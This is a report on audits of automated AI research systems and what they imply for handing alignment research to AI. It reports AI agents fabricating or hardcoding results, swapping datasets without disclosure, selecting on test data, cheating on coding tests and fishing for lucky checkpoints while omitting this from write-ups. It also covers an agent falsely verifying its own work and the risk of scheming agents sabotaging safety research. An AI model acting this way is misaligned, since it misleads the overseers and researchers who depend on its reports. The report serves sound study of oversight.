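# What audits of AI scientists imply for delegating alignment research to AI

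## What are AI scientists, and what is the plan to delegate alignment research?

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out a research project from idea to experiments to written paper, with little or no human help. Many of these systems study machine learning itself, because the experiments can be run entirely on a computer. Outside researchers have begun to audit them. An audit here is an examination of a system's research output by someone other than the system, using a stated method and producing findings that can be counted. Several AI companies and research groups plan to give AI systems a growing share of alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check easily. The audits are the most direct record of how automated research goes wrong, but they mostly cover ordinary machine-learning papers.

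### From idea to paper, and what an auditor looks at

Attempts to build AI scientists predate today's chatbots. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam studied yeast genetics. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through such cycles. King, who led the Adam project, reserves the term "AI scientist" for systems that revise their hypotheses in the light of experiments. He classes software that plans and runs computational research as "agentic scientific systems". By his definition, a language model that writes a paper is not necessarily an AI scientist. Most people now use the term more loosely, for any system that gets from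 an idea to a paper mostly on its own.

The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues released in 2024. It starts from a small working program, such as one that trains a toy language model. A large language model proposes changes and searches the literature to check whether anyone has already tried them. It edits the program, runs it, reads any error message and tries again until the run finishes. Then it collects and plots the results and decides whether to do more runs. It writes the manuscript section by section, including citations. Finally, another language model call reviews and scores the paper, a stage that King describes as simulated peer review.

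Each stage produces something an auditor can examine. Suppose a manuscript reports that a new method reaches 84% accuracy, averaged over five runs. An auditor with only the manuscript can ask whether that figure is plausible and whether the comparison with older methods is fair. But the code might run the method only once. The logs might show that the system tried twelve versions of the method and reported the one that did best on the test data, which is called post-hoc selection. Running the code again might give 79%.

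Paper-level review means judging research from the finished manuscript alone. Most peer reviewers work this way, and so does the built-in reviewer of The AI Scientist, which receives only the text of the paper. An artifact audit also covers the code, the logs and re-run experiments.

### What alignment researchers do

From the outside, much alignment research looks like any other machine learning. A well-known training experiment is the weak-to-strong study that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves, and since no such AI was at hand, they let a weak model stand in for the people. They trained a strong model on the weak model's partly wrong answers and measured the "performance gap recovered":

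(strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

The weak model might score 60, while the strong model could score 80 if trained on correct answers. If the strong model scores 70 when trained on the weak model's answers, the training has recovered half the gap.

An evaluation measures how a finished model behaves. One design gives a model coding tasks with no legitimate solution and counts how often it tries to cheat the tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so 45% of the time by default. An interpretability study examines what happens inside the model. For example, a researcher might train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect when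 the model is making a statement it represents as false.

Other alignment research consists of conceptual arguments that don't center on an experiment. For example, Hubinger's 2019 account of "gradient hacking" describes how a model that understands its own training might behave in ways that influence how training changes it, and so protect goals that its developers would want to remove. Researchers can look for early signs of this in today's models, but for a much more capable system the argument depends mostly on reasoning.

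### Crisp tasks, hard-to-supervise tasks and proxies

Whether a check can catch an error depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they take from Jan Leike, a longtime leader of alignment teams. A crisp task has a clear criterion of success, such as a score or a proof, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets it. Some researchers call such tasks outcome-gradable. Proving a theorem is the standard example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Once someone has pointed out an error like this, experts have little to disagree about, because a sign is either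 right or wrong.

Fuzzy tasks lack such a criterion, but some are still easy to supervise. Hardly anyone can write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people are good at recognising one. Hard-to-supervise tasks are those that have no clear criterion and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A lab could average out random mistakes by hiring more reviewers, but reviewers who share a blind spot will all approve the same wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed, on little evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether.

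Alignment research contains more of this than capabilities research does. Someone trying to make a model better at coding can train it, run a coding benchmark, change something and repeat, and the benchmark measures something close to what they want. Someone trying to make a model safe wants to know whether it would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't responsibly give it that chance to find out. So researchers measure an alignment proxy, something observable that they use in place of the property they can't measure directly. Examples include the cheating rate on impossible coding tasks and the reading of a probe. Another common kind is the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test ways to detect or repair the misbehavior.

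A single study usually mixes both kinds of task. In the weak-to-strong experiment, training the models and computing the recovered gap are crisp tasks. Judging how well results from a weak model teaching a strong one apply to people supervising a superhuman AI is a hard-to-supervise task, and the study matters for safety only to the extent that this judgement is right. Even work that seems crisp involves smaller judgements of this sort. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent searches for bad behaviour in another model. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results.

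### Agent N vouches for Agent N+1

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people build a more modest AI system, capable enough to do alignment research and aligned enough to rely on, and let it help them work out how to align arbitrarily powerful AI. In July 2023 OpenAI turned this into a programme called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, when both leaders left, but others kept working on the idea. Bowkis and colleagues name Leike's proposal and 2025 versions by Clymer and Carlsmith as the inspiration for their own model of the plan.

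In that model AI development is a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning its successor, Agent N+1. Their combined evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of whether the next system is safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues write it as

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. This is a fairly narrow notion of safety, since an agent that now and then cheats on a coding test can still count as non-scheming. The estimate has to show low risk, and it has to be calibrated: if developers assign a 1% risk to each of many agents, about one in a hundred should turn out to scheme. When the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.

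The logic resembles a proof by induction. The base case is Agent 0, which must not be scheming. Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on, up to systems far beyond human ability. The hope is that each agent will be close enough in capability to its successor to do the research that the successor requires.

Bowkis and colleagues add that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research too, the assessment must also estimate whether anyone will be able to evaluate that research well enough to get the next assessment right. An agent with no hidden objective could still fail this condition.

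People hand over more of the work in later stages. In the early stages, agents optimise alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor other models, while humans choose the targets and put together the safety assessment. Humans also make most of the hard judgements, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment or whether a model has merely learned to do well on the metric. Later, the agents propose new research directions and metrics and assemble more of the assessment themselves, perhaps using concepts that no human researcher has worked with before. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that point to that of a funding body judging the results of its grants.

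The plan can fail if Agent 0 is scheming after all and sabotages the research. It can also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then the developers at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a third case, in which there is no sabotage but the assessment looks convincing and contains errors that nobody has noticed. Audits of AI scientists might provide evidence about this third case.

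### How much research AI does in late 2026

Before 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. For about the next two years they pasted in snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 agents have written and edited whole files.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it expects that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It also admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported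 that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at about the same time for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) highlights estimated rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation. According to The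 Rundown AI, staff whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks with a discoverable true outcome and left out uncertain cases. This is a sensible way to measure success, but it almost necessarily excludes hard-to-supervise work, which matters for anyone who wants to apply the figures to alignment. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

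There is less public evidence about Anthropic, but its announcement was more striking. The company's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two, with automated research plausibly behind a substantial part of the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy applies when the company either observes or expects such a doubling, and that Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

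METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits how far outsiders can check the reasoning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's July models may already have crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

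Agents already do a good deal of research inside the companies that would carry out the delegation plan, but their performance has been measured mainly on tasks with checkable answers. Audits of AI scientists are similarly skewed toward checkable work. A study of probes and a paper on image classifiers rely on the same sort of code and leave the same sort of logs, and an agent that reports the best of twelve runs in one will presumably do so in the other. But inferring "this system is safe to deploy" from "the probe is 95% accurate" has no counterpart in the image-classifier paper, and re-running the code does not test that inference. It is therefore unclear whether an error record measured on ordinary machine-learning papers applies to alignment work.

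## How often does automated research go wrong, and how?

In 144 papers written mostly or entirely by AI, about one reported result in five did not match the code or data behind it. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues got this figure by splitting the papers into 6,978 claims and having a coding agent check each one. They call each mismatch a "fabrication", which is a little unfortunate because the word suggests an attempt to deceive, which the check does not test for.

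### Checking papers one number at a time

A claim, for this purpose, is a single number in a table or results section, or the label of a figure. The coding agent first lists every claim in the paper. Then it reads the paper alongside the code and any saved logs and looks for contradictions, such as code that trains a different model from the one the paper describes. Reading settles some of the claims. For the rest, the agent runs the experiment if it can. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

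- Verified: the code, or a run of it, supports the claim.
- No code files: the agent cannot find any relevant code.
- Insufficient evidence: there is relevant code, but not enough to decide.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different input data from the data in the paper.
- Experiment fabrication: the code carries out a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the number differs from what the code produces or the logs record.

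A claim with several faults is counted only under the earliest one (data, then experiment, then result), so the count for result fabrication is probably somewhat too low.

The agent verified 50.0% of the claims, could not check 28.8%, and found 21.2% to be fabricated. Among the claims it could check, about 30% were fabricated. Experiment fabrication was the most common type, at 16.8% of all claims, compared with 3.0% for result fabrication and 1.4% for data fabrication.

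Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the errors by cause. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, the code used a simulated or hardcoded value in place of part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from a wrong formula or metric, and 18.8% from code that ran steps differently from the paper's description. In 85.9% of the result fabrications, the number in the paper conflicted with a log or results file that the system had saved. One paper reported an effect of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2. Data fabrication usually meant using synthetic data in place of a real dataset, often because the system could not find the real one.

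One example of a hardcoded result comes from a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Its main table gives the proposed method, BiCA, a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. The paper defines success rate as the share of episodes that reach the task goal within a step limit, so measuring it requires running episodes and counting successes. The evaluation script instead takes a fixed value of 0.85 and adds random noise from a normal distribution, which produces a spread that looks like ordinary variation between runs.

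Rerunning this script would again give a result close to 85%, so an auditor who only compared rerun results with reported ones would pass it. Most reviewers who see only the manuscript would pass it too, so someone has to read the code to find the problem.

Six AI researchers checked the 144 fabrications that the tool had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, so false alarms are rare. But nobody searched those papers for fabrications the tool had missed, and a second test suggests it missed many. Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same 30 papers, using OpenAI's Codex as the coding agent instead of Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its findings, nearly twice as many. Some of that gap may arise because the two agents split papers into claims differently, but 21.2% still looks more like a lower bound than a best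 estimate.

### The spread between systems, and the FARS result

The papers came from five sources, which differ so much that the average describes none of them.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
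| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

The last column needs some care, because a paper with more claims has more chances to get one wrong. The accepted conference papers contain about 90 claims each, and the MLR-Agent papers about 18.

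The "fabricated" column also makes the 27 accepted papers look better than they should, because more than two thirds of their claims could not be checked. These papers account for roughly five in six of all the unverifiable claims in the audit. Of the claims the agent could check, 37% were fabricated. People also contributed to these submissions, so some human involvement evidently did not prevent the errors.

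FARS (Fully Automated Research System) is a closed system from the company Analemma. Only three of its 30 papers contained any fabrication, and all of the errors were fabricated results. Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS benefits from more advanced models and a more elaborate arrangement of several cooperating agents. That may well be part of the reason, but judging by the other rows of the table, how constrained the task is seems to matter at least as much as the age of the model. The AI Scientist ran on 2024 models and still had 82.5% of its claims verified, because it works from fixed datasets and ready-made code that it only has to modify. MLR-Agent, a year newer, had to write its experiments from scratch and did far worse. There is no public information on whether FARS starts from templates.

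Good record-keeping probably explains why so few FARS claims were unverifiable. It does not obviously explain why so few were wrong, since an auditor with complete records should find more errors. However, a claim can pass based on the code and saved results alone, without a rerun. The low mismatch rate is probably real, but no one knows whether it would stay as low on harder or more open-ended research.

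A low mismatch rate also doesn't make the research good. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 102 FARS papers with an automatic reviewer calibrated to the scoring scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Only one paper reached 6, the acceptance threshold.

### Four controlled experiments

Counting mismatches in finished papers reveals little about how the mismatches arose. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to the system that Lu and colleagues released in 2024. Each test gives the system an opportunity to take a particular shortcut and is designed so that taking it leaves evidence.

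All the experiments use an invented task, so that the language models cannot have memorised the answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes that either satisfies or breaks a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The AI scientist has to develop a classifier that learns the rule from labelled examples.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems peek at the test data by secretly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. The flipped labels follow no rule, so even a classifier that has learned the true rule perfectly can score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that ceiling would suggest that the system had trained on the test examples.

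They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking. However, The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling in five runs, with three perfect scores and one of 97.48%. In these runs it often used only a sample of the data provided or invented a new dataset. Agent Laboratory used a subset in one run and made up its own data in another, where the reason recorded in its logs was faster prototyping. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either, so a reader could see a perfect score with no way of knowing that it came from a different dataset.

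The next trap concerned metrics. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable ways of scoring a classifier. One was

shape-weighted accuracy = (sum of C over correctly classified sequences) ÷ (sum of C over all sequences)

where C is the number of different shapes in a sequence. The other does the same with colours. They then corrupted the test labels in a way that dragged down one of the two scores more than the other. A system that wanted to look good would report the higher score and drop the lower one.

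Luo and colleagues found no evidence that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 deliberately misused metrics. The problems they found were closer to carelessness. When the prompt listed the shape-weighted metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering choice. When the colour-weighted metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both metrics in 16 of its 40 runs with something else, such as the training loss or a metric of its own.

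The systems also had to pick four benchmark datasets out of 20, which ranged from very easy to very hard but had random names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly across five levels of difficulty when it had no other information. When it could also see the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. Datasets with high previous scores are the easy ones, so favoring them makes a new method look stronger than it is, whatever the reason.

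### Picking the winner on the test data

The last of the four experiments is the most worrying. Both systems try several versions of a project, and a language model scores or compares them to decide which one goes forward. That model has access to the test results. Good practice in machine learning is to keep the test data out of such decisions and use it only once, at the end.

Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and picked five candidate versions from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They ran the selection step ten times per project, then reversed the test scores, left everything else unchanged and ran it again. A selection step that relied only on training and validation results would have made the same choices both times.

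The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the best training results in 82.0% of the original trials, but in 31.5% once the test scores were reversed. It never picked the candidate with the worst training results in the original trials, but did so in 49.0% of the reversed ones. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less. It picked the candidate with the best training results in 78.5% of the original trials and 43.5% of the reversed ones.

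Suppose a system tries twelve variants of a method that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 examples. Luck alone will typically move each score up or down by about 1.4 points. If the luck is independent between variants, the best of the twelve will on average score about 2.4 points above its true accuracy. A gain of that size is enough for a paper in many subfields. Every number in the paper could match the code and the logs, so a check like the one in *FABSCORE* would find nothing wrong.

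The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates results in practice, since training and test scores rarely rank real candidates in opposite orders. The problem is also partly a flaw in how people designed these two systems, which a developer could fix by hiding the test results from the selection step.

Newer agents have done much the same thing without any such step built in. In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a test in which agents had to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to try to match a technique from a recent human paper that they had not seen. Neither came close. Both then repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show that both models recognised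 this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

### Thin evidence and abandoned plans

An AI scientist can report its results faithfully and still have run too few experiments to learn anything. Zhang and colleagues looked for both this problem and mismatches. They gave three general-purpose coding agents short guidelines and 13 topics in computer science, and each agent wrote three papers per topic. The 117 papers cost about $9 each. Two of the researchers inspected every paper together with its code and logs.

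They called a paper underpowered if, for instance, it tested one small dataset where a reader would expect several, or used one random seed for a result that varies between runs. They also recorded plan/execution mismatches, where an agent planned a comparison or an ablation (a test that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters) but never ran it.

| Share of each agent's 39 papers | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
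|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings do not match the code and logs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered | 41.0% | 25.6% | 82.1% |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |

All three agents had the same setup, so the gap between mismatch rates of 5% and 77% has to come from the agents themselves. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, an average of 13.2 per paper, but finished in about four hours, whereas Claude Code took 13. Kimi Code invented some results and reported baselines it had never run. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per paper and often labelled its papers as pilot studies. This kept its claims in line with its evidence, but 41% of its papers were too thin to support much of a conclusion. Codex would rank far ahead on mismatches alone, but Claude Code would rank first on strength of evidence.

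More computing power didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the GPU-based topics with faster hardware, the average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

### Harder problems, newer models

The most demanding of these audits, and one of the most recent, is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, were asked which follow-up to their own published or forthcoming work they would like to see. Their answers yielded 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. The scientists also set conditions for a successful follow-up, some about the science and others about integrity. One integrity condition is that every number in the follow-up paper must trace back to an entry in the logs.

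Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. They could read all the conditions in advance, had the original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit. If an agent stopped, Lee and colleagues relaunched it up to five times so that it could review and improve its own work.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers, the text and the code did not match. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. (A paper can appear in more than one of these counts.)

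A paper failed the strict check if it violated even one integrity condition. Under a softer rule that passed papers meeting 90% of the conditions, six of the nine agents still did not get any papers through. Those six include Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the failures were not limited to obsolete models. The other three agents did much better. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four.

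GPT-6 Astra was both one of the agents tested and the grader. Lee and colleagues had it grade each paper four times and took the majority verdict, but this only reduces random errors. If Astra tends to grade work that resembles its own more favorably, that bias will affect all four grades. Its lead over the other agents is therefore less certain than the overall failure rate.

The types of error differ slightly from those of the older systems. Lee and colleagues found hardcoded results presented as computed ones in two of the 135 papers, so this crude shortcut may be becoming less common. But 23 papers used held-out data during development, which is similar to the peeking that Luo and colleagues looked for and did not find.

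Many agents failed even though they knew the conditions and had several chances to check their work. To see why, Lee and colleagues read the working logs of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in verifying its own work. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but only wrote down the shortfall or settled for something worse, when it could have gone back to fix the problem.

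In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its script for launching experiments left out one of the settings for all four, so four planned experiments never ran. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it could not detect the missing four and reported 41 out of 41 complete. The agent kept trusting the program in later reviews.

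For these reasons, the FARS result is weak evidence that newer models have stopped making such errors. Several of the agents in *Into the Unknown* were at or near the frontier in August 2026, and most of them still misreported their work on difficult, open-ended tasks.

### Errors that no comparison of numbers would find

Epoch AI has tested the newest models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research projects or running pilot experiments. It grades the output against the standard it expects of a human employee. In October it gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

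The November round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models reached the employee standard, again.

The criteria cover every aspect of quality, down to whether a chart is too cluttered, so a score of 65% does not mean that 35% of the results were wrong. The scores may make progress look slower than it is, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

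In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they may produce, so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Hong and colleagues found that Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own setup had caused them.

That example contains no fabrication in the sense of *FABSCORE*, because the runs took place, they failed, and 22% is the correct figure. An auditor who traced every number back to the logs would have marked it as verified. The mistake is in the conclusion drawn from the number, which most of the audits barely examine. Chen and colleagues chose numerical results as their unit because code can confirm or refute them. That is reasonable, but a paper with a perfect score could still be wrong about what its results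 mean. *Into the Unknown* goes further, since its scientists also set conditions on analysis and explanation, which 104 of the 135 papers failed to meet.

### Old models, missing baselines and unknown intent

The error rates also go out of date quickly. Some of the papers in *FABSCORE* came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Luo and colleagues had to replace a model because its developer had retired it. *Into the Unknown* shows signs of improvement. OpenAI's agents went from six honest papers to 11 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's Opus models went from none to four between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent wrote only 15 papers, and one of the systems being tested was also the judge, so it would be rash to extrapolate, but the best current systems can't be assumed to still get a fifth of their numbers wrong.

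The audits also don't show whether AI scientists are worse than human researchers, because none of them applied the same checks to the code and logs behind a comparable set of human papers. Humans also choose baselines that flatter their results and lose track of which run produced which number, and it would be very useful to know how often.

A mismatch alone doesn't show what the agent intended. Another Agents4Science paper reported an improvement on real datasets that rested on values typed into the code, which contained the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data". An agent that wanted to hide the substitution would be unlikely to label it, so this looks more like a placeholder that nobody replaced. Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints is harder to excuse, but even Owen and Bye, who have the transcripts, say it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects intentional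 cheating, confusion or incoherence.

Whether an agent is confused or trying to get past the checks matters a good deal for predicting what it will do when the checks change. A confused agent will keep making the same sort of mistake, while one trying to get past the checks will look for a mistake they don't cover. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a particular number is right.

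## Which errors does review of the finished paper miss?

Most of the errors described so far came to light because someone checked the code or logs. People who oversee a busy research agent will usually start with its write-up, and many will stop there. Luo and colleagues tested how much less an auditor catches by reading only the write-up.

### The same cases with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues collected research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 and built a set of 200 cases for each of four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and post-hoc selection. They labelled the cases by hand, and half of each set had the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged every case twice, once with the finished paper and a description of the task, and once with the logs and code as well. Both times the prompt contained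 rules for spotting the flaw, and the model had to answer yes or no.

Two rates describe how well a check like this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed cases it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound cases it flags. If the check flags cases at random, the two rates are about equal.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | TPR | FPR | Accuracy, with logs and code | TPR | FPR |
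|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor with only the paper got 51.4% of these cases right, where random guessing would get 50%. When checking for data leakage, it flagged sound papers more often than flawed ones, though with 100 of each that could easily be chance. It rarely suspected post-hoc selection, which makes sense, because a paper that reports the best of twelve versions can read exactly like one that reports the only version.

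Poor benchmark choices and post-hoc selection occurred naturally in the two systems' work, but leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent, so Luo and colleagues planted them. To plant a leak, they edited the code so that the training set included the test set, then changed the logs to match. They mention no change to the manuscript, so an auditor with only the paper may have had nothing to find. This is realistic, since a real leak needn't leave a trace in the text either, but it makes the leakage row weak evidence of how well the model reads papers.

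The auditor also had the advantage of knowing what to look for. Luo and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as a general-purpose auditor. Someone who didn't know which flaw to expect would have to run all four checks on every paper, and the false alarms would pile up. If the four checks err independently, the chance that a completely sound paper gets at least one false flag, even with the logs and code available, is

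1 − (0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73) ≈ 77%

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the logs. A better model might not help much with the paper alone, because the paper often lacks the necessary information.

Luo and colleagues published an updated version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. It adds a fifth flaw, dataset fabrication, which covers replacing, altering, subsampling or inventing data without saying so in the paper. Accuracy in this version is 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with logs and code. More recent work, such as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites these figures. The higher numbers don't show that auditing has improved, because the set of flaws changed, but the gap between auditing with and without logs and code is at least as large as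 before.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

Accuracy on a set where half the cases are flawed doesn't tell an auditor what to believe about one particular paper. For that, the auditor needs a guess at how common the flaw is and a way to update it. The standard way uses odds, the chance that the flaw is present divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR ÷ FPR

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − TPR) ÷ (1 − FPR)

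Suppose 20% of papers have some flaw, so the odds are 1 to 4. The overall rates from the earlier version, which gives them flaw by flaw, lead to these results:

| Result of the check | Odds multiply by | Chance of the flaw, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, paper alone | 1.06 | 21% |
| Pass, paper alone | 0.95 | 19% |
| Flag, with logs and code | 2.6 | 39% |
| Pass, with logs and code | 0.31 | 7% |

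Auditing the paper alone barely changes the estimated chance that it has the flaw, whatever the verdict. When the auditor also has the logs and code, a flag justifies a closer look but not rejection, since about three in five flagged papers would still be sound. A pass is more useful, because it lowers the chance of the flaw from one in five to about one in fourteen.

A pass is weaker evidence against some flaws than others. If an auditor starts with a 20% estimate that a paper has data leakage, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.22 and lowers the estimate to 5%. For post-hoc selection the multiplier is 0.45, so the same starting estimate falls only to 10%. This weakness matters because post-hoc selection is built into how both systems choose their results.

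The updated version probably supports somewhat stronger multipliers. With logs and code, its accuracy is 81.5% and its F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, is 0.81. If half the cases are flawed, these figures imply a true positive rate of about 79% and a false positive rate of about 16%. A flag would then multiply the odds that a paper is flawed by about 5, and a pass would multiply them by about 0.25. If 20% of papers are flawed, a flagged paper would be slightly more likely flawed than not. The same calculation for the paper alone gives about 1.3 for a flag and 0.9 for a pass, so reviewing only the paper still provides almost no information.

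### Comparing the paper with itself

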